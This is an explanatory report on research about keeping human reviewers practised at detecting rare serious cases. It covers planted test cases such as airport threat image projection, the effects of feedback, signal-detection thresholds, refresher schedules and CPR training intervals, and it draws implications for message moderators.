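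So reading more images did not raise the hit rate, but radiologists who regularly worked with cases more likely to be cancer had a higher one. This fits the idea that clearing healthy images is mainly practice at clearing. But the screening specialists may have been just as able to recognise cancer and simply needed stronger evidence before flagging an image. Radiologists who do diagnostic work may also have chosen it because they were already good at it. The same doubt applies to a study by Gillett and colleagues, cited by Tatel, in which doctors with more exposure to a skill were better at it (r = 0.60).

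### Finding out the answer

Without feedback, a reviewer can repeat the same mistake every week and become more practised at making it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, argue that experience builds expertise only when the task is predictable and the feedback is immediate and accurate. Ordinary work often doesn't meet these conditions. Rottman, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, point out that a misdiagnosed patient may never get the right diagnosis, and that if another doctor does correct the mistake, the first doctor may never hear about it. Doctors sometimes learn of a mistake from a malpractice subpoena or by running into a colleague.

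Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often felt that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. The physician examined their tongues by hand, without washing between patients, and so infected them. Each new case seemed to confirm the physician's skill at diagnosis. A message reviewer who only hears about false alarms has a milder version of this problem, because every report makes caution about escalating seem right.

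An employer might do better to return answers in batches than after every case, as long as the batches include cases the reviewer cleared. Schmidt and Bjork report that more frequent feedback improves performance during practice but can make people worse at a later test. Feedback after every case also tends to make people stricter when targets are rare. It's unclear how long a reviewer can wait for an answer and still learn from it, since Kahneman and Klein stress quick feedback and the experiments on spacing out feedback were mostly short.

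### The effort of deciding

Practice that feels easy may do little good. Schmidt and Bjork describe an experiment by Landauer and Bjork in which people learned names and then had to recall each one three times. The method that produced the best performance during practice led to the worst recall half an hour later. When the three attempts came one after another, people got about 95% right during practice but 33% later. With four or five other items between attempts, they got 43% right during practice and 41% later. Later recall was highest, at 48%, when the gaps grew longer each time.

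Recalling something, known as retrieval practice, strengthens memory of it more than looking at it again. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Rowland found that people who practised by taking a test scored half a standard deviation higher on a final test than people who restudied. The advantage was larger when the final test came more than a day later. Most of these experiments tested memory for facts or words, but others found a benefit when people learned to sort photographs of birds into families, which is closer to a reviewer's work.

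A reviewer who clears twenty copies of the same joke needs to recall almost nothing after the first, but an ambiguous message makes the reviewer recall what distinguishes a threat from a performance. Thinking about the case afterwards may add to the benefit. *The Effects of Practice Schedule and Critical Thinking Prompts on Learning* (Helsdingen, van Gog and van Merriënboer, 2011) found that prompts to think critically after each case improved performance on new cases when people practised in random order. A review form could include a similar prompt, such as which detail, if different, would have changed the decision.

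### Doctors who answer questions all year

American medical boards, which certify doctors in specialties such as anaesthesia, have tried frequent small tests on a large scale. Certified doctors used to keep their status by passing an exam every six to ten years. In 2014, the anaesthesiology board began testing a replacement in which doctors answer short questions throughout the year and get immediate feedback. All 24 boards now offer something similar, according to the American Board of Anesthesiology (2026).

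Rottman and colleagues, whose review the boards commissioned, give several reasons for the change. Doctors' knowledge declines unless they keep it current. They are poor judges of what they need to study, partly because people underestimate how much they will forget. Answering questions also helps them remember the material, especially when the questions are spread out and come with feedback. Many boards let doctors consult references while answering, so that the questions test reasoning more than rote memory.

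The anaesthesiology programme sets 120 questions a year, and doctors rate their confidence after each answer (American Board of Anesthesiology, 2026). Sun and colleagues (2026) analysed two years of results from 25,404 doctors. The doctors answered 68.3% of questions correctly the first time they saw them and 75.5% on the first repeat, typically 314 days later.

A gain of seven points may understate what the doctors learned. The board says the repeated questions were ones the doctors had got wrong. If that was true of all of them, the doctors had originally scored zero on these questions, so 75.5% is a large improvement. Some of it would have happened without feedback, because doctors can guess correctly or learn the answer at work. The study can't show how much, because it had no comparison group that got the questions without feedback. Since the questions were the same, the doctors may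 also have remembered the answers without getting better at recognising the problems in patients.

This evidence is about knowledge, and Rottman and colleagues leave for future research whether the programmes improve doctors' judgement or their patients' care. A 2019 review by Phillips and colleagues found that spaced questions improved health workers' clinical behaviour as well as their knowledge, but only some of its studies were randomised, and some relied on workers' own reports of what they did. Comparing disciplinary records would not settle the question either, because conscientious doctors may both keep up with the questions and avoid disciplinary action.

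For a message reviewer, the equivalent would be a short written case every few days, with an explanation afterwards. This would probably help the reviewer remember the signs of a serious threat. It would help less with noticing those signs in a long, unsummarised conversation, because the writer of a short case has already picked out the details that matter.

### Do people rehearse carelessness?

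Practising on low-stakes decisions could teach people to rush, because they may not take much care when little is at stake. The anaesthesiologists seem to be a good example. Most completed their questions in the last few days before a deadline, and they spent an average of 26.8 seconds on each new question. At that pace, a year's questions take less than an hour.

The rest of the data don't look much like carelessness. More than 94% of participants completed every required question each year, typically over eight to 12 sessions. Wrong answers took longer than right ones (30.7 seconds against 25.0), which suggests that haste didn't cause most of the mistakes. This doesn't rule out some rushing, because hard questions take more time and produce more errors. The doctors also had a fair idea of when they were guessing. They were right 84.4% of the time when very confident and 53.6% when unsure.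 Still, about one in six very confident answers was wrong, which supports Kahneman and Klein's warning against using confidence as a test of accuracy.

These doctors needed to keep their certificate, and they rated 95% of the questions as relevant to their practice. A reviewer with a queue of hundreds of trivial messages has less reason to try. Rottman and colleagues expect people to put in effort when the benefits seem worth it, so reviewers whose employer rewards only speed are likely to rush their decisions.

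The objection is stronger when it concerns people's decision thresholds. The search and dot experiments showed that these thresholds can persist after the conditions that produced them have ended, so a threshold that suits small decisions could carry over to a serious case, where it would be wrong.

The formula for the best criterion, c, shows how much this could matter. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 2 for both small and serious cases. One in five small cases needs action, and missing one is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the best c is 0.35. Serious cases are one in a thousand, and missing one is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, so the best c is zero. A reviewer who applies the small-case criterion to serious cases will catch 74% of them instead of 84%. Even a careful reviewer could make this error, and more practice on small cases would not correct it.

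### Two weekly caseloads

Two invented reviewers show how the conditions work together. Each reads 400 messages a week, and neither has seen a serious threat for a year. Reviewer A's messages are nearly all song lyrics, jokes and insults. Reviewer B's include 60 ambiguous messages that may call for a small action, such as contacting a user who made a vague threat against a named person.

| Condition | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
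|---|---|---|
| Same cues | Mostly looks for swearing and familiar jokes | Looks for a target, a plan and the means to carry it out |
| Positive or borderline cases | Almost none | 60 a week, of which 20 need action |
| Known outcome | Hears only about false alarms | Gets a colleague's independent judgement of all 60, plus a random sample of cleared messages |
| Real effort | Clears most messages at a glance | Writes down a decision and a reason before seeing the answer |

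Ambiguous messages are hard to judge, so suppose Reviewer B has a d′ of only 1 for them and a c of zero. In an average week, Reviewer B will act on about 14 of the 20 messages that need action, miss six, and act needlessly on about 12 of the other 40. Over a 50-week year, that gives Reviewer B about 300 misses to learn from. Reviewer A will make 20,000 decisions in the same year and may not learn of any misses.

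Reviewer B's caseload could still fail to keep their judgement sharp. The colleague might share Reviewer B's blind spots, and then the feedback would confirm Reviewer B's mistakes. To reduce that risk, the colleague should see the whole conversation and judge each message without seeing Reviewer B's answer. More seriously, vague threats may not resemble real plans closely enough for the skill to carry over. Reviewer B would then get better at judging vague threats but would still need practice on serious cases, which the ordinary queue can't supply.

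## Does planting known cases in the workload help?

An ordinary queue contains too few serious cases for reviewers to practise on, but an employer can add some by slipping cases with known answers, called planted cases, into the real workload. The idea dates back to at least 1964. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who wrote that year that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to help radar monitors and factory inspectors.

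Planted cases give reviewers practice at recognising serious cases, which might slow the loss of skill. They also make serious cases seem more common, which should counteract people's tendency to require stronger evidence before flagging a case when such cases are rare. The experiments have mostly tested this second effect.

### How Threat Image Projection works

Many airports plant cases with software called Threat Image Projection, or TIP. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it works for cabin baggage:

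1. The software takes an X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other forbidden item from a library and merges it into the image of a passenger's bag. Airports typically do this to between 1% and 4% of bags.
2. A screener who suspects a forbidden item presses a button.
3. A message immediately tells the screener whether the image contained a fake.
4. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the fake, since the same bag could hold a real weapon. If it did not, officers search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosive.
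5. The software records whether the screener caught or missed the fake.

Under European Union rules, screeners who catch too few fakes must take extra training and pass an image test before they can screen bags again, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores. In the United States, an archived TSA web page, *Threat Image Projection*, presents the system as daily on-the-job training that keeps officers' skills sharp.

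At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, 2.9% of bags contained a fake, and the average screener was shown 345 fakes every six months, or about 13 a week. The airport had a library of about 1,000 images for each of its two types of X-ray machine and replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.

Threat image projection (TIP) gives screeners practice, feedback, a higher rate of threats and a score that their employer can see. An airport that uses it can't easily tell which of these makes a difference, but laboratory experiments can test some of them separately.

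### A burst of frequent targets

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to stop people missing rare targets. According to Peltier and Becker, these included pairing up searchers, making people answer more slowly, mixing common targets with the rare ones, and inserting bursts in which targets were frequent. Only the bursts raised detection, and they also raised false alarms.

In Chen and Howe's *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), people searched 1,000 simulated bags for weapons, which appeared in 2% of them, and got no feedback. At intervals they searched ten bursts of 40 extra bags, half of which contained a weapon, and got feedback on each bag. They missed no larger a share of the weapons in the 1,000 bags than in the bursts. Their ability to tell bags with weapons from bags without (d′) stayed about the same, so they had become more willing to report a weapon without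 getting better at recognising one. The number of planted weapons was very large, at 200 compared with 20 in the rest of the task.

In Chen and Howe's account of the 2007 experiments, a second remedy also helped in some searches. When people searched for any kind of tool, adding a common tool helped them find a rare one. But when they searched for water bottles and guns, putting a bottle in 44% of the bags did not help them find a gun that appeared in 1%. This account is hard to reconcile with the statement that only the burst worked, but it agrees with later evidence that a planted case has to resemble the real one.

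Bursts have also worked on professionals. The one set of bags with frequent threats that helped newly trained airport officers was a burst, and Evans and colleagues tried another on cytologists. Chen and Howe report that both groups became more willing to report a target, even in the rare-target cases that followed, and that their d′ also rose. They suggest that a burst improves d′ only in tasks where rarity had lowered it. They also note that the effect fades within a few dozen cases, so a message reviewer who sees a burst of serious threats in the morning might be as reluctant to flag one by lunchtime as before.

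Other remedies have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, such as tracking people's eyes and showing them which parts of a display they had not yet looked at. Becker and colleagues credit another remedy, telling people to pick the object most like a target, with eliminating the low-prevalence effect completely. But this instruction makes people pick something in every display, so Gillies and Kosovicheva added a second step in which people decided whether the object really was a target, and the effect came back.

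### Scattering the planted cases

TIP scatters its fakes through the day. In the first of four experiments, Becker and colleagues tested whether scattering planted cases works as well as showing them in a burst. They asked 102 students to look for a letter T among L-shaped figures. In one block, the students saw 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, and got no feedback. In the other, they saw 250 displays of the same kind plus 50 planted ones. After each planted display that contained a T, a red circle marked where the T had been.

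About half of the students saw the planted displays in a burst in the middle, and half of those displays contained a T. The other students saw planted displays that were scattered and all contained a T. The researchers counted only the ordinary displays. Students found more Ts in the block with planted cases, and improved about as much with either arrangement. They also searched a little longer before answering "absent" (2.99 seconds against 2.76). But the scattered displays included 50 Ts and the burst only 25, so the experiment doesn't show that scattering would work as well as a burst with the same number of Ts.

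The second experiment tested whether planting one target helps people find another. The researchers asked 160 students to look for two targets at once, a T among Ls and an O among Qs. Each target appeared in 15 of 150 ordinary displays, but the number of the 50 planted displays that showed each one varied. The table gives the effect on hits in Cohen's d, and the last column shows how common the target was with the planted displays included.

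| Share of planted displays with this target | Effect on hits in ordinary displays (d) | Overall prevalence of this target |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 (could be chance) | 7.5% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 12.5% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 20% |
| 80% | 0.60 | 27.5% |
| 100% | 0.82 | 32.5% |

A target that the researchers never planted gained nothing. Planting only the other target had even made it rarer, since it now appeared in 7.5% of displays instead of 10%. (The effect for 50% looks large partly because it combines results for both targets, which makes it less noisy.)

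### Where people look

In a third experiment, Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 students to find out why planted cases help. Each display now had 24 figures. One target appeared in 80% of the planted displays and the other in 20%. The hit rate in the ordinary displays rose from 68.0% without planted cases to 75.6% with them.

When cases were planted, the students began each search by favouring figures that resembled the frequently planted target. They missed 12.5% of targets because they never looked at them, down from 17.8%, which accounts for about 5 of the 7.6 points gained. The rest came from recognising more of the targets they looked at, an improvement that could easily be chance. The students did not search more thoroughly. Before correctly answering "absent", they looked at about 16.5 figures when no cases were planted and 16.8 when they were, a difference well within chance.

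This is encouraging for baggage screening, where a screener has to find the gun before recognising it. It's less clear what it means for a one-line message, because a reviewer reads the whole line anyway and planted cases can't do much to teach them where to look. In a conversation of several hundred lines, planted cases might teach the reviewer which parts to read closely.

Becker and colleagues think that planted cases may raise sensitivity, because hits went up and false alarms did not. But false alarms were so rare in all four experiments that the researchers could not calculate d′ and might easily have missed a change in criterion. For someone with a 1% false-alarm rate, a change in criterion alone that lifted hits from 68.0% to 75.6% would raise the false-alarm rate only to 1.8%, or about one extra false alarm in the 120 ordinary displays without a target. The eye movements are better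 evidence that people searched more effectively.

The fourth experiment, with 81 students, tested whether the feedback matters. About half received it after each planted display. Both groups found more targets in the block with planted cases, and the improvement did not differ reliably between the groups. For the frequently planted target, hits rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted cases work mainly by making a target seem more common.

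The researchers still recommend feedback, partly because people miss about 30% of planted targets, and targets they don't notice can't make targets seem more common. Students who received feedback also found more targets overall (75.1% against 68.0%). But that comparison includes the block without planted cases, in which nobody received feedback, so some of the gap may have existed from the start. Feedback also seemed to help with the rarely planted target, but the reported p-value of 0.042 matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

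### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100

If planted cases work by making serious ones seem more common, an employer needs to know how many to add. Suppose that a share p of the N real cases is serious and the employer wants a share q of everything the reviewer sees to be serious. The number of planted cases, x, has to satisfy

(pN + x) ÷ (N + x) = q

which gives

x = N(q − p) ÷ (1 − q)

If one case in 10,000 is serious, planting 100 serious cases among every 10,000 real ones raises the apparent prevalence to 1 in 100, because the reviewer then sees 101 serious cases among 10,100. Someone who reads 400 messages a week would see four planted ones.

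| Apparent prevalence | Planted cases per 10,000 real ones | Extra cases to read |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1% |
| 10% | 1,110 | 11% |
| 50% | 9,998 | 100% |

So raising the rate of serious cases to 1 in 100 adds little work, but it may not be enough. Volunteers who searched for tools still missed 30% of them at that rate, compared with 16% at 1 in 10. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the formula for the best criterion gives a c of about 2.3 at 1 in 100, down from 4.6, for a reviewer with a d′ of 2. That reviewer would still miss nine serious cases in ten.

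The employer may also need to plant several kinds of case, because Becker's second experiment suggests that detection depends on how common each kind of target seems. A message reviewer might have to watch for ten kinds of serious threat that have little in common. To make each kind appear in 1% of messages, the employer would have to raise the overall rate to 10% by planting 1,110 messages for every 10,000 real ones.

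No experiment described here started from a rate near 1 in 10,000. Becker and colleagues began at 10% for each target, and Wolfe and colleagues at 2%. A modest rise in the rate might still help, because players of the luggage game were far better at finding items that appeared more than 1% of the time than the very rarest ones, though unfamiliarity with the rarest items may explain part of that gap.

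### Planted cases or a second reader?

In Australia and England, two people read each breast-screening mammogram. Chen and Howe asked whether the second reader's time would be better used on planted cases. In one arrangement, two people searched each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, but about 42% of the images they saw were planted and contained a target, which raised the apparent prevalence from 4% to 44%. Everyone looked at the same number of images in both arrangements, and a reviewer checked the suspicious ones.

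In the first experiment, people looked for a faint letter T. Planted cases probably raised the hit rate (odds of about 9 to 1) and probably raised false alarms too (6 to 1). The evidence that they improved d′ was weaker, at about 3 to 1. The second experiment used blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Hits and false alarms rose again, and d′ was about the same with and without planted cases. Chen and Howe had hoped to go on to a clinical trial but decided they could not recommend one.

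The result is less discouraging than it sounds, because the comparison was with two people working without planted cases, not one. One person with planted cases did roughly as well as the two. Using one person instead of two may save little or no time, though, because people took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no T when there were planted cases, and 13.5 seconds when there were not. Only 14 people searched images in each experiment, too few to rule out a moderate improvement in d′.

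### What airports have found

Field evidence for TIP is thin, given how many airports use it. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which threat detection improved at airports that had adopted TIP compared with those that had not. Screeners also said it made the work more engaging. But nobody assigned TIP to airports at random, so those that adopted it may also have had better training or newer machines. The United States classifies TIP results as sensitive security information, which makes it hard for outsiders to study how well the system works.

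The data from Buser and colleagues cover nearly 1.2 million fakes and 728 screeners over four years. The screeners' average hit rate on fakes rose during that time. Skill decay would have lowered it, so the rise fits the idea that regular planted cases keep people in practice. But the screeners may have learned to recognise those particular fakes, since most of the library stayed the same from year to year. The airport may also have trained or selected its staff better. All the screeners worked with TIP, so the data can't show how they would have done without it.

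The airport also ran covert tests, in which people it had recruited tried to carry real forbidden items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fakes did better in these tests, so TIP must exercise or measure something relevant to finding real weapons. But on average, screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for fakes.

The laboratory experiments were too short to show whether planted cases preserve a skill over months or years. Regular practice at recognising realistic serious cases probably helps preserve the skill, but the size of the benefit is unknown.

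### Fakes that look fake

A planted case is good practice only if the reviewer has to recognise it in the same way as a real one. TIP merges its images automatically, so a bomb may seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe, or lie at an angle when everything else in the tray is straight. Sometimes the image is technically perfect but implausible, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it.

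Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic in one of these ways. The share was 65% when the software had projected the fake onto loose items in a tray, and 8% when it had put the fake in a bag.

A screener who learned to look for these oddities could score well and still miss real bombs. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) gave the same images to 83 other screeners in a simulated screening task. Screeners were more likely to spot a fake that was badly aligned with the objects around it, but a fake that seemed to pass through another object was no easier to find. About one image in six was badly aligned. The researchers estimated that without this fault the airport's miss rate on fakes would rise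 only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

Easy scenarios distort the score far more. The detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower when the researchers left out images with little clutter. A real attacker would presumably hide a bomb among other things, so a screener who catches 90% of fakes would probably catch a smaller share of real bombs.

An employer who plants messages has similar problems. A colleague who writes fake threats may use tidier spelling than real users do, or post them from accounts with no history. Reviewers will learn these signs quickly, especially if their pay depends on the score. Adapting real past cases would avoid some of these problems, if reviewers don't remember the cases.

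### Threats missing from the library

Planted cases can only represent threats that somebody has thought of. Bainbridge warned that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, and Becker's second experiment suggests that training on foreseen faults may not help with unforeseen ones. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommend a large library of planted cases that represents the items screeners have to find.

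At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, bombs made up 60% or more of the library, and guns and knives made up most of the rest. In the covert tests, bombs were not much easier to find than guns, which suggests that screeners' attention didn't simply follow these shares. The odds of finding a knife were only about half those of finding a gun, although the library for one type of machine had about as many knives as guns. Some items are evidently harder to see than others, however often screeners practise on them.

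Planting may also help people find targets that are similar but not identical to the planted ones. In the 2007 burst experiment, people improved even though the planted guns and knives were different examples from the ones they were tested on. Becker and colleagues suggest that planting a varied set of guns, knives and bombs might prepare people for weapons in general. Their experiments can't settle this, because the letters they used as targets were chosen to have little in common.

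For message reviewers, the safest approach is to vary the planted cases as widely as possible. If every planted message threatens a school, reviewers may get better at noticing threats to schools without getting better at noticing a calm message from someone planning to attack a former partner.

### The cost of extra alarms

When planted cases work by making reviewers less strict, someone has to deal with the extra false alarms. If a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and their c falls from 1 to 0.5 after the employer starts planting cases, their chance of catching a serious message rises from 50% to 69%. In 10,000 real messages, one of which is serious, their false alarms rise from about 227 to 668. At that rate, the reviewer has to read more than 50,000 messages, on average, to catch one additional serious case, and raises about 2,300 extra false alarms in the process. Checking those would take a supervisor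 about 190 hours at five minutes each.

An employer may gladly accept that trade-off to prevent an attack, but it is harder to accept at a checkpoint. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) report in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* that screeners often take only about six seconds per image, and that rejecting a bag usually leads to a hand search while other passengers wait.

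An employer also needs to count false alarms, because the TIP score leaves them out and a screener could get an excellent score by rejecting nearly every bag. The system in Buser's study recorded only how many bags without a fake the screeners had rejected. Many of those rejections were not false alarms, because the bags contained oversized bottles or laptops that passengers should have taken out. Planting some cases known to be harmless would let the employer see whether reviewers were catching more threats or just raising more alarms.

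### When an alarm might be a test

If an employer plants 100 cases for every real one, reviewers learn that a serious case has a 99% chance of being a test. This matters little if the reviewer only has to press a button, since that is also how to pass the test. It matters more if the reviewer has to read back through a long conversation or wake a manager at night, because few people will do that with much urgency for a message that is probably fake.

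TIP avoids part of this problem by revealing the fake as soon as the screener presses the button, so nobody calls the police about a gun that isn't in the bag. But Buser and colleagues cite a warning by Schwaninger that screeners may assume a bag is safe after seeing a message that it contains no fake.

That assumption would usually be correct, which makes it hard to prevent. The reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a c of 0.5 will escalate about 738 of 10,100 messages, including 69 of the 100 planted ones. Once the software has identified those, about 669 alarms remain, of which on average fewer than one is a real threat. After hundreds of alarms that were neither tests nor real threats, a reviewer could easily stop taking the next one seriously. The employer should therefore require the same follow-up for every alarm that is not a test, rather than let the reviewer decide which ones to check.

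Covert tests avoid the problem because no message appears and the item really is in the bag. Buser and colleagues recommend running them often alongside TIP, so that screeners expect threats the software did not create. But covert tests are expensive, and the researchers analysed only about one for every thousand fake images, far too few to make weapons seem common.

Employers can tell reviewers that some cases are planted, as long as reviewers don't know which ones they are. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted images and why they were there, because nobody could run such a scheme in a hospital without the radiologists' knowledge. The participants still became more lenient. The screeners in Buser's study also knew about TIP.

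Someone other than the reviewer has to be able to recognise a planted case. Otherwise, when a message reviewer escalates a planted threat, the next person in the chain may call the police or contact a user who doesn't exist. The software should stop a planted case after the reviewer has recorded a decision but before anyone outside the team acts on it. It should also tell the reviewer immediately that the case was planted, because a reviewer who waits until the end of the week to find out whether a threat was real may spend that week assuming it was not.

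## Which refresher training and minimum-practice rules work?

Planted cases give reviewers practice during their ordinary work. Employers can also take reviewers out of the queue for refresher training, to go over a skill after a period of little use. Another option is a minimum-practice rule, which bars people from a job unless they have done it a set number of times recently. Researchers have tested refresher training in randomised experiments. There is much less evidence for minimum-practice rules, which come mostly from regulators.

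### When to hold the first refresher

People remember material better if they study it in two sessions spaced apart than in two back to back, even when the total study time is the same. Psychologists call this the spacing effect. To find the best gap between sessions, Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, taught 1,354 people 32 obscure facts.

In the first session, people went through the questions until they had answered each one correctly once. In the second, 0 to 105 days later, they answered every question twice more and saw the right answer each time. They took the final test 7, 35, 70 or 350 days after that. The researchers randomly assigned people to 26 combinations of the gap between sessions and the delay before the test.

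At every delay before the test, recall first improved as the gap between study sessions grew, then slowly worsened. With a longer delay, the best gap was longer but made up a smaller share of the delay.

| Time from second session to test | Best gap between sessions | Gap as a share of that time | Improvement in recall over no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 43% | 10% |
| 35 days | 8 days | 23% | 59% |
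| 70 days | 12 days | 17% | 111% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 8% | 77% |

Cepeda and colleagues estimated the best gaps from curves fitted to their results, but the improvements are for the best gap they tested. People also took a multiple-choice test, which is closer to a reviewer's work because it requires recognition. The best gaps on that test were similar, and the improvement at 350 days was 60%.

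Cepeda and colleagues summarised the recall results in a formula, where g is the gap in days and t is the number of days since the second session:

recall = A × (1 + 0.011t)^(−R)

A = 0.76 + 0.24e^(−0.017g)

R = 1 + 0.092 × (ln(g + 1) − 3.453)²

A longer gap between two sessions lowers recall immediately after the second, because people have forgotten more by the time they return. It also slows forgetting from then on, but only for gaps of up to about a month. The best gap balances these two effects.

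For a test 350 days later, the formula predicts recall of 7% if the two sessions are one day apart, 15% if they are a week apart, 19% at 23 days and 13% at 105 days. Waiting too long therefore lowers recall less than returning too soon. The formula is less reliable when the second session immediately follows the first. It predicts that people would recall five times as much with the best gap as with no gap, but in the experiment they recalled 1.77 times as much.

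An employer who can hold only one refresher in the year after a training course should therefore hold it about a month after the course, not the next day. Cepeda and colleagues suggest waiting at least several months if people need to remember the material for several years.

The experiment doesn't show how often to repeat a refresher, because each participant had only one and then took a test on a fixed date. Reviewers have to be ready on any date. They also have to recognise serious cases they have never seen, while participants answered the same 32 questions each time.

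### Monthly and yearly practice

A trial of training in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) gives better evidence on how often to practise. Hospital staff learn CPR, which involves pressing repeatedly on the chest of someone whose heart has stopped, but may seldom need it. In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned people to practise on a manikin every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months for a year. The participants were nurses at a hospital in Sudbury, Ontario, according to the medical school NOSM (2019).

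In each session, the nurses did CPR for two minutes at a time, with coaching and a visual display of their performance. They stopped when they met the standard or had made three attempts. The standard required at least 90% of compressions to be 50 to 60 millimetres deep, at a rate of 100 to 120 a minute, with the chest fully released after each one. Only 5% of the nurses met it at the start.

A year later, the researchers compared 167 nurses:

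| Practice interval | Met the standard after a year |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

The monthly group did significantly better than each of the others. The differences among the other three groups are too small to rely on. With about 42 nurses in each group, the gap between quarterly and yearly practice is only four or five people. An employer who moved from yearly to quarterly refreshers because of this trial might gain very little.

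The trial doesn't isolate the effect of spacing, because nurses who practised monthly also practised more in total and had practised more recently when they took the final test. This matters little to an employer, since any monthly programme would have the same advantages. Monthly practice also takes little time, with three two-minute attempts a month adding up to 72 minutes of CPR a year.

Even so, 42% of the nurses who practised monthly fell short of the standard, which was demanding. The trial doesn't show whether weekly practice would have helped more, or whether monthly practice suits skills that depend on judgement. A manikin can measure the depth of every compression, but a message reviewer needs someone to explain why a conversation was or was not a serious threat.

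### What to do in a refresher

A refresher could mean practising the task, taking a test or studying the procedure. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, compared these in three experiments with 80 engineering students each. In the first week, students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated waste-water plant, a task that operators of real plants seldom do and could easily forget. They had to carry out at least 13 steps in the right order within three or four minutes while monitoring the level of a tank.

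A week later, a quarter of the students had no refresher. The others spent about 30 minutes on one of three kinds:

- **Practice:** they started the plant four times and could consult the manual.
- **Skill test:** they started the plant once, alone with the experimenter, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them.
- **Symbolic rehearsal:** they did exercises on a computer without running the plant, such as putting the steps in order or finding the errors in a faulty sequence.

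In the third week, everyone had to start the plant without help. In the first experiment, the steps always came in the same order. In the second, the last steps depended on a temperature reading. In the third, students had to carry out two sequences at once. The table shows the average share of possible mistakes that students made on their first attempt in the third week.

| Refresher | Fixed order | Steps depend on a reading | Two sequences at once |
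|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| Skill test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Students who had practised made the fewest mistakes in every experiment, but their advantage over students who took the skill test was statistically significant only in the second. Taken together, the refreshers clearly reduced mistakes in the first and third experiments, but their benefit in the second could have been due to chance (p = 0.085).

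A single half-hour of practice could make a large difference to how much gas the students purified. In the third experiment, students without a refresher purified an average of 490 litres in the first week and 44 in the third. For those who practised, the average fell from 435 to 294. These figures exaggerate the loss, because Frank and Kluge counted the best of each student's four attempts in the first week but only the first attempt in the third. They did this for every group, so the comparison between refreshers is still fair.

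Frank and Kluge found no advantage for the skill test, although retrieval practice usually helps people remember facts better than studying them again. But students in the practice group started the plant four times, while those in the test group started it only once. The experiments therefore show that four runs with a manual are at least as good as one run under pressure, but not that practice is better than testing when people do the same amount of each.

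The evidence is stronger against refreshers that leave out the task itself. In the second experiment, students who had taken the skill test produced 160 litres in the third week, while those who had done the computer exercises produced less than one litre. Frank and Kluge also report that in their earlier work from 2014, carrying out the procedure as a test was more effective than answering questions about it. This suggests that judging complete conversations would help message reviewers more than a quiz on the company's definition of a threat.

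All this happened within three weeks, among students who had just learned the procedure. In *What should I do now?*, Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025) tested short refreshers in the chemical industry and found that virtual reality training led to fewer errors and faster responses in emergency scenarios. This suggests that short refreshers can also work outside the laboratory, at least for people who have to carry out an emergency procedure.

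Some people may need refreshers more often than others. In a summary of research on complex skills from Ruhr University Bochum, Marina Klostermann writes that people with greater cognitive ability, motivation and experience are more likely to keep a skill for a long time. An employer could give everyone refreshers on a fixed schedule, or give extra ones to people whose performance has slipped.

### Handing the task back for ten minutes

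Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested both kinds of schedule on people monitoring automation. In three 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation, participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic system handled the engines. They also had to notice when that system failed.

Detection was poor in every group for the first 40 minutes of automation. In the middle of the second session, the researchers handed the engine task back to everyone in one group for ten minutes. In another group, they handed it back only to people whose detection was below a set level. Control groups never got the task back. After automation resumed, both groups that had been handed the task detected significantly more failures than before.

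The participants had been monitoring for less than an hour, hardly long enough to lose a skill, so the ten minutes of manual work probably helped in another way. It may have drawn their attention back to the engines, made them trust the automation less, or taught them what a failure looked like. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but all three concern monitoring a system that usually works, which is also the problem for a reviewer who has begun to defer to software.

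A later experiment, reported in Jones (2007), *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, found no lasting benefit. Jones gave 27 students repeated five-minute manual spells, separated by about 20 minutes of automation, while another 27 used automation throughout. Students detected more malfunctions during the manual spells, but the improvement disappeared when the automation resumed. The manual spells may have been too short. Jones could also easily have missed a moderate effect, because each combination of schedule and automation reliability had only nine students.

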